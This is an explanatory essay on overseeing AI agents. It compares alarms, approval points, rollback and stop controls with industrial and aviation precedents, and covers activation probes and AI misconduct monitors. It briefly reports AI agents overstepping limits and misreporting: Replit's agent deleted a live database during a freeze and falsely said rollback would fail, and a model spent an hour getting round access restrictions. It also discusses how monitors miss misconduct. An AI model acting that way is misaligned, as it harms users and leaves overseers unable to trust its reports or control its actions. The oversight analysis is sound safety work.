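In HIPPO, DeepSeek-R1 does the reasoning and GPT-4o organises the text into topics and subtopics. GPT-4o also marks places where the user's knowledge would help, such as an assumption about their budget, and the software stops there to ask the user. An early version stopped at every step, which demanded too much attention. The software also filters out questions that closely resemble earlier ones, because people found the repetition frustrating.

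Users can add, rewrite or delete any part of the tree. The software then gives the edited reasoning back to DeepSeek-R1, which uses it to write its answer. These edits reach the model, unlike edits to a reasoning summary, but only a developer with access to the raw trace could build such a tool.

Each participant worked through one personal dilemma with HIPPO and another with plain reasoning text that they could also edit. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can't manage their money. Participants then rated both systems from 1 to 7. These are some of the average ratings.

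| Rating | Editable text | HIPPO | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

People could edit the text in both versions, so the ability to edit doesn't explain the improvement in control. One participant said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Even with the tree, people seldom changed anything unless the software asked them a question. If that is typical, a well-placed question may help people steer more than the freedom to edit everything does.

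The higher confidence is harder to interpret because, with nine ratings, at least one could easily cross the usual 5% threshold by luck. A strict correction would lower the threshold to about 0.6%, and only the ratings for control and making sense of the topics would pass. The average for caution also doesn't show how divided people were. Seven felt more cautious with HIPPO, seven felt less cautious and two saw no difference. One person who became more trusting said they had spent longer on the reasoning and expected the answer to reflect their feedback.

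Pang and colleagues conclude that HIPPO lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous reasoning, but the study didn't measure this. A dilemma about one's parents has no correct answer, so nobody could count the errors that participants caught or missed. The results show that people liked the tree, as the airline pilots liked their predictive dial, and that they felt better informed.

A better test would use tasks with known answers and put errors into some of the reasoning, including subtle ones such as a misread lease. It would also need many runs without errors, so that participants don't expect one every time. One group would see only the answer, another a reasoning summary, and a third the raw trace or a tree. The researchers would calculate *d′* for each group.

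### Reading the numbers inside a model

None of these displays can show latent reasoning, because there is no text to summarise or arrange. Researchers have to look instead at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that learns to detect one kind of information:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is a list of activations, and *w* and *b* are numbers that engineers fit to labelled examples. They could run a model on hundreds of leases, some with monthly rent and some with quarterly rent, and fit a probe that estimates the probability *p* that the model has taken the rent as monthly. The probe could run alongside the budget task with little extra computation. But somebody would have to think of rent periods beforehand, and a probe for rent periods wouldn't detect a misread salary.

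A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. To check for this, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The list *v* represents a concept, such as "quarterly", and *α* sets how strongly to add it. If the model now calculates £19,200 instead of £57,600, the activations affected its calculation of the rent. Adding *v* is also a way to steer the model, since it changes the reasoning without sending a message. Only someone with access to the model's internals can do this, and too large an *α* can make the output incoherent.

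Anthropic's researchers used this kind of check in 2025 on a small example of latent reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku could name the capital of the state that contains Dallas without writing down the state. The researchers identified activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with the equivalent for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the activity was a real intermediate step.

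The researchers also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. The answer was correct, but the researchers could tell that the description was wrong only because they had examined the computation itself.

Anthropic's researchers reported that these tools gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a person could need hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. That is too slow for anyone to follow a twenty-minute budget run. Researchers have also tested small experimental models that reason in latent steps. On short maths problems, they know which intermediate values to expect, and those values often appear when they translate the latent steps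 into words. A budget is harder to check this way because there are many acceptable ways to draw one up, and nobody has a list of the right steps to compare with.

Other tools use a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences. A supervisor could then ask "What rent figure is the model using?" without a probe for that question. But if the describer has evidence that the model is reading a lease, it can produce a plausible sentence about rent without decoding anything from the activations. Researchers therefore need to compare its answers with those it gives without access to the activations, or ask about a fact that is available only in the activations.

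### What a display can be checked against

Plant displays can be badly wrong, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Texas City showed. But separate instruments measure a water tank's level, inflow and outflow, and the level must change by the difference between the two flows, so a false reading can reveal itself by contradicting the others. No such law constrains a reasoning summary, which one model writes from text that another model wrote. If the first model had misread a lease, for example, its reasoning and the summary would still agree.

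AI displays differ a good deal in what could expose an error in them.

| Display | Where its content comes from | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning summary | A model's account of the raw trace | The raw trace, if the reader has it |
| Raw trace | The reasoning model | Altering the text to see whether the answer changes |
| Reasoning tree | The raw trace, rearranged by another model | The raw trace, or editing a step and running the model again |
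| Activation-reading tool | The model's internal numbers | Altering the numbers to see whether the output changes |
| Record of tool calls and saved files | Software outside the model | The files and messages themselves |

We can use the checks on the trace and the activations to find out whether the displayed reasoning influenced the answer, but not whether it is true. Even a perfectly faithful trace of the budget run would contain the incorrect line "rent: £4,800 a month". It would pass the checks because altering that line would change the budget.

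HIPPO has a smaller version of the same problem. When the user points at a sentence in the answer, HIPPO highlights the reasoning that supposedly supports it. GPT-4o chooses these links by comparing the meaning of the sentence with that of the reasoning. The links show which parts of the reasoning would support the sentence, but the model might have reached it in some other way.

To check the work, the treasurer needs information that didn't come through the model. Budgets have a kind of conservation law, because the opening balance plus income minus spending must equal the closing balance. Checking this catches faulty arithmetic but not the misread rent. Last year's bank statement is a better check because it shows that £19,200 went to the landlord and doesn't depend on how anyone read the lease.

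Ordinary software could build an ecological display from these pieces. For each large figure in the draft, it would show the passage the model relied on, last year's actual payment and the ratio between the two years. The software can also confirm that the passage appears in the lease. A rent three times last year's would stand out, as the separating lines do on the tank display, without any access to the model's reasoning. But a cost that is new this year would have no earlier payment to compare it with, and a treasurer who saw a plausible deficit would have no warning that the model was about to deal with it by cutting someone's job.

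## Alarms, approval points and stop controls

A display helps only while someone is looking at it, and the treasurer has other work to do. Other interfaces determine when she steps in. An alarm calls her back to the screen, an approval point makes the model wait for her answer, a rollback reverses what the model has done, and a stop control ends the run. Industry has long experience with all of these, and they have been much better at halting and reversing work than at getting people to notice what is wrong with it.

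### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted Texaco's oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators spent about five hours trying to bring the plant back to normal. Liquid was building up in part of it because a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* by the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's safety regulator. The liquid eventually reached the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. One of those pipes broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

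HSE's investigators found that the control room's two operators had received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. About 87% of the alarms in the system had high priority, so the priorities didn't help the operators choose which to deal with first. The screens also gave no overview of the process, so the operators couldn't easily see that more liquid was going in than coming out.

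HSE lists other causes, including poor maintenance and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed. It also found that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might not have changed that decision, but would have given the operators more time to think about it.

### Limits on alarms, and whether they helped

Industry bodies later wrote guidance on how many alarms one operator can handle. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws on two of these documents, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191. It describes an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

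Emerson, a company that sells control systems, gives a typical set of targets.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms in a day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |

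At Milford Haven, the final alarm rate was 250 every ten minutes. The operators received nearly a full day's allowance of alarms in eleven minutes.

Plants can reduce their alarms. Ng and Ueda, in *Alarm Rationalization for Improving Safety*, describe a project that cut nuisance alarms by 66% and conclude that the plant became safer and more stable. Ng worked for the plant's operator and Ueda for Yokogawa, which sells the service. Snelgar, in a university project at a site that had never managed its alarms, studied the most troublesome alarms over six months and identified changes that were forecast to reduce the alarm rate by 40%.

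A lower alarm count doesn't prove that operators find faults sooner. An engineer could meet every target in the table by deleting useful alarms. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* finds that the usual measures focus on the number of alarms, and proposes assessing instead how informative each alarm is and whether the operator can act on it. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 may require cutting alarms to about a tenth of their original number, and that companies struggle to do this without making operators less aware of the plant.

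A convincing test would give the same faults to crews in a simulator, some with the old alarms and some with the reduced set, and measure how quickly each crew found the cause. Before-and-after counts from a single site can't replace that test. The accidents are good evidence that alarm floods make things worse, but there is little evidence that these particular limits prevent accidents.

The charity's software could immediately use one idea from the guidance, IChemE's definition of an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. "Rent is three times last year's payment: check the lease" would meet that definition, but "Spreadsheet saved" would not. If the treasurer received twenty messages like the second, they would learn to ignore the one about the rent.

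### Automated monitors as alarms

OpenAI's misconduct monitors are also alarms, although software handles them before any person does. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) reported that the company's system for its own coding agents reviewed sessions after they had ended, so it could help staff learn from a bad run but could not interrupt it.

The system has since become faster and more elaborate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for internal use, after which people respond: activation probes, a model that reviews runs, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system can page staff and that, according to OpenAI, it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it monitors.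 A similar system monitors how customers use tools with GPT-6 Astra.

A refinery alarm goes off when a measurement passes a fixed limit. OpenAI's reviewers have to judge what a model is trying to do, which lets them detect things no fixed limit could, such as an agent working around a restriction, but makes their mistakes harder to predict. The reviewers also rely partly on a chain of thought that is becoming less informative, whereas a pressure gauge doesn't become less accurate as the plant becomes more capable.

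The two systems also differ in what happens when nobody decides. At Milford Haven, the plant kept running while the operators worked through the alarms. At OpenAI, a flagged process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Stopping by default is a sensible remedy for people's reluctance to shut something down on uncertain evidence, but 30 minutes is still long enough that a run like the treasurer's would have finished ten minutes before the deadline.

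### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose one run in every 1,000 contains serious misconduct. This isn't far from OpenAI's own replay of coding tasks, in which its monitor flagged about one Astra run in 1,600. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 runs:

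| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are real, which is about 4%. In general, if a share *p* of runs is bad, and TPR and TNR are the rates at which the monitor flags bad runs and clears good ones,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{p\times\text{TPR}}{p\times\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

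This monitor would score about 0.88 (0.90 × 0.98) on the monitorability measure that Guan and colleagues used. By design, that measure doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, so a monitor can get an excellent score even if 24 out of 25 of its alarms are false.

People often ignore alarms that are usually false. In an experiment published in 1995, Bliss and colleagues gave students alarms of varying reliability while they did another task, and most responded about as often as the alarms were true. If staff did the same here and picked alarms at random, they would investigate about four of the 90 real cases.

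A second layer of checking can greatly reduce the number of false alarms that people have to review. Suppose another reviewer examines only the 2,088 flagged runs, again keeping 90% of the real cases and clearing 98% of the false ones. It passes on 81 real cases and about 40 false ones, so about two thirds of the remaining alarms are real. If a person needs ten minutes for each, the work falls from 348 hours to about 20, but the two layers together miss 19 bad runs, compared with 10 for the first layer alone.

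This calculation assumes that the layers make independent mistakes. If both read the same chain of thought, and it leaves out what the model was doing, the second layer will tend to clear cases it should keep. The autopilot's position check on the Royal Majesty had the same weakness. OpenAI's use of activation probes alongside reviewers that read text is therefore better than using two reviewers that read the same text, because a probe might detect something the model didn't write down.

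### When pilots had to give consent

An alarm leaves the work running until someone responds, whereas at an approval point the automation proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. Aviation researchers call this management by consent. In one survey, most of the 206 airline pilots strongly preferred it to automation that acts on its own, and the reason they gave most often was control. They were more willing to let the automation act first when they were busy, short of time or dealing with something unimportant.

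In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested whether consent gives pilots real control. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed how to carry out each instruction, and the pilots could refuse. Every descent contained a conflict that a careful pilot should have refused or corrected.

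Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, used two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction didn't make sense, such as when it told the crew to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction was reasonable but the automation carried it out wrongly. They explain that earlier research hadn't examined this distinction, and that their survey had suggested it might matter. They also varied the time pressure and whether the display used graphics or text.

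The pilots often missed the conflicts and accepted changes they should have stopped. They did worse under time pressure, and worst with implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) gives a real example of automation that does too much. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the approach, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But the restrictions still apply if the new runway is parallel to the old one. The pilot confirms that the runway has changed and doesn't check for other changes.

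Olson uses the term "expectation-based monitoring" for when pilots check particular readings to confirm that the system did what they asked, instead of scanning all the instruments. Pilots can efficiently find out whether a request went through this way, but they are likely to miss changes that nobody requested.

Putting the information on the screen doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another simulator study that Olson reviews, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error on it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. When a system loaded air traffic controllers' instructions straight into the flight computer, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were also less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot.

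As in Kessel and Wickens's experiment, faults were much more frequent than in ordinary work, so the pilots probably performed better than they would on the job. On the other hand, they knew that nobody would die in a simulator, which may have made them less careful.

A request for the treasurer's approval might read, "Correct the rent and rebalance the budget?" She would look at the rent line, see the right figure and accept. But rebalancing might remove a post, which the request doesn't mention. A better request would list every line that will change, starting with the changes she hadn't asked for. Ordinary software can produce that list by comparing the two versions of the file, so the list needn't rely on the model's description.

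### Approving an AI agent's plan

A person can also approve a whole plan before work begins. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested this with 248 people in *Plan-Then-Execute*, a paper presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2025. Participants used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise its execution, some could do both, and some could do neither.

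The agent worked well when it had a good plan and people were involved in carrying it out. But participants too readily trusted plausible plans that were wrong. Being able to edit a plan helps only people who can see what is wrong with it, and errors are hard to spot in a fluent list of steps.

These results agree quite closely with the pilots', although the people, tasks and technology were completely different. They also suggest that some errors are easier to catch during the work than before it. A plan for the treasurer's budget would probably include the correct step "read the lease", and the mistake would appear only when the model read the lease.

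Other trials have been more encouraging, but they measured different things. In a study of Cocoa, a tool that lets people and an agent write a plan together and divide up its steps, 16 researchers found the agent easier to steer than one in an ordinary chat window, and no harder to use. Microsoft tested its Magentic-UI agent with another AI model playing the user. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when the simulated user had extra information about the tasks. This is good evidence that an agent can use help, but real users, unlike the simulated one, may get bored or approve requests just to dismiss them.

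Anthropic reported in 2026 that people approve 93% of the permission requests they get from Claude Code. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But it does mean that someone who clicked "yes" out of habit would nearly always be right, and that the habit would be hard to detect from the approval rate. Reviewing requests also takes time. If the treasurer got 30 during her run and spent 20 seconds on each, she would lose ten minutes.

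Approving actions one at a time can also miss where a run as a whole is heading. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that, for this reason, controls on single actions are no longer enough for models that work for hours or days. In its example, a model spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access to upload its work. Each step of the treasurer's run could likewise look reasonable, because opening the lease, updating a total, reducing a deficit and emailing a colleague are all normal parts of drafting a budget.

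In management by exception, people let the automation work and step in only when something goes wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, presented controllers, pilots and dispatchers with future air traffic situations in which aircraft would choose their own routes. Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence to justify restricting an aircraft, but waiting for better evidence left them little time to solve the problem. Approval points avoid this dilemma by fixing the moment of decision in advance, so they seem most useful just before an action that can't be reversed.

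### What can be undone

A person can be less careful about approving work that they can easily reverse. The usual way to make work reversible is to save a state, which means keeping either a full copy of the data or a log of every change with the old and new values. To roll back, the software restores the copy or works backwards through the log, restoring each old value. Databases have worked this way for decades. They can also group several changes into a transaction, so either all take effect or none do. If the charity's software treated the whole budget run as one transaction, nobody else would see a half-changed budget.

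Undoing an AI agent's work means restoring at least its files and its conversation, and restoring only one can cause new errors. If the treasurer restores the spreadsheet but the conversation still contains "rent: £4,800 a month", the model may make the same cuts again. If she rewinds the conversation to minute one but doesn't restore the spreadsheet, the model will find a post missing from the budget and have no record of removing it.

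The coding agent Claude Code saves the state of files before it edits them and lets users restore the code, the conversation or both. But it doesn't track changes it makes by running commands, such as deleting a folder, so users still need a separate backup or version history.

They also shouldn't ask the agent whether a rollback is possible. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and it worked.

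Rollback can also destroy good work. If a colleague corrected the salaries in the shared spreadsheet in minute eighteen, restoring the version from minute thirteen would bring back the part-time post but lose her corrections. A log of separate changes is better than a full copy here because the treasurer could reverse only the model's changes, though some of the colleague's figures may depend on what the model changed.

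Outside the software, there may be no old state to return to.

| Action by the model | What the treasurer can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a post from a spreadsheet | Restore the old version | Decisions people made from the wrong version |
| Writes an email and leaves it as a draft | Delete the draft | Nothing |
| Sends the email | Send a correction | The recipient has read it |
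| Pays a supplier | Ask for the money back | The supplier may refuse or delay |
| Publishes a list of donors | Take it down | Copies that other people made |

Engineers use the term "compensating action" for a step, such as a correction email or a refund, that makes up for an earlier action without undoing it. In the budget run, the team leader would receive one email asking about handover dates for a job cut and another explaining that there was no job cut, and might reasonably feel uneasy about both.

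The simplest remedy is to delay actions that can't be undone. The charity's software could hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue until the treasurer has looked at the finished budget. In the original run, the email went out in minute sixteen and the budget arrived in minute twenty, so with a short delay the email would still have been a draft when the budget was ready. A queue would not suit work that depends on quick replies, and it needs to cover every route by which the model can act.

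Tang and colleagues found that damage that was hard to reverse was rare in the coding sessions they studied, but programmers have unusually good version histories, which a charity doesn't have for its payments and emails.

### Stopping a run in 35 seconds

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system for stopping the models it uses in research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The service halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The company repeated the figure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its account of how it handles models from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that training runs have no internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects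 that a model has reached the internet.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. A model needs permission from OpenAI's servers each time it asks for more computation, and the servers refuse that job's next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a layer that temporarily stores permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

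Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the jobs it covers until it is working again. Staff would soon notice this, unlike the failure of FirstEnergy's alarm program, which gave no sign that it had stopped working.

A stop control needs a direct connection to the monitors. An earlier OpenAI alert evidently worked, but *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that it did not lead to the stop the company expected.

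The 35 seconds begin with the decision to stop, which may come long after the model has gone wrong. If staff take the full 30 minutes to assess an alert, the stop accounts for less than 2% of the total time. An instant stop would help mainly when a monitor can pause the job without waiting for a person. A fast agent could also do real damage in 35 seconds, since it might have time to write a couple of thousand tokens and make several tool calls. Refusing further computation doesn't necessarily end a program the model has already started on another machine.

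OpenAI's customers use different controls. 凤凰网 reports that the company's public services run on a more centralised design and already have ways to take a model offline. The treasurer has an ordinary stop button that ends only her run.

Suppose she presses stop in minute fifteen. That helps, because the email never goes out. But the part-time post is already missing from the spreadsheet, the totals may be half updated, and she can't see why on the screen. She still has to find out that the model misread the lease (diagnosis) and then get it to use the right rent (redirection). If she only restarts the run, the model may misread the lease again. A pause that preserves the reasoning and the files would give her a better starting point than a stop that discards them, provided she can see enough to use it.

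Machine designers distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop first. The same choice exists when stopping an AI model. An immediate stop is right for a model that is breaking into another system, but if a model is editing a budget, letting it finish writing the open file first would leave the budget in a better state.

People also hesitate to stop a process even when they can, as the staff at Milford Haven did. A good stop control causes so little disruption that someone will use it while the evidence is still uncertain. How disruptive a stop is depends heavily on how much work is lost.

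### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these controls a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

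The EU has postponed Article 14, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The requirements on stopping are much more concrete than those on understanding. An inspector can press the button and see whether the system halts. It is harder to test whether a person can "duly monitor" a system, and the article doesn't require a provider to show anyone a chain of thought. A company might meet the monitoring requirement with good instructions, clear outputs and a record of actions. That could be adequate for a system that scores loan applications one by one, but less adequate for a model that works alone for an hour.

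The treasurer probably wouldn't benefit anyway. The Act treats systems as high-risk if they are intended for decisions about promoting or dismissing staff, but a general assistant that drafts a budget isn't normally sold for that purpose, even if its draft cuts a post.

The companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and most can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. The code asks them to send the AI Office a report on each such model, including developments that affect how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. As Constantin pointed out during the argument over Astra, this turns the 2025 recommendation by Korbak and colleagues into a report to a specific office. OpenAI has published a framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law.

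The code requires companies to report a decline in monitorability but not to prevent one, and it sets no minimum level. The reports go to the AI Office, not to the people who use the model. They could still matter, because regulators who receive comparable reports from several companies could see a trend that no single company has to disclose publicly.

### Which controls have the best evidence

Of these controls, undo has the strongest evidence that it works, but only for changes inside the software, not for emails or payments that have already gone out. Engineers can test it completely by changing a file, restoring it and comparing the result with the original, and databases have relied on it for decades. It works even if nobody understands the mistake being undone.

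Emergency stops have a long record on industrial machines, and a company can measure how quickly a stop control halts a job. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds is therefore credible. There is much less evidence that people or monitors decide to stop AI models early enough for that speed to matter.

Milford Haven and earlier accidents leave little doubt that a flood of alarms makes a crisis harder to manage, but most of the evidence for limiting alarm rates comes from counting alarms. The monitors companies now use on AI models are newer, and their value depends on how rare misconduct is and how much the models write down.

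Approval points come last, even though some of the best experiments are about them. In those experiments, trained pilots and ordinary users both accepted bad proposals that looked reasonable, especially when the harm lay in something they hadn't asked for. An approval point just before the email in minute sixteen would still be worth having, because the treasurer might ask why anyone needed to discuss handover dates. A request in minute two to approve "annual rent: £57,600" would help only if she divided the figure by four.
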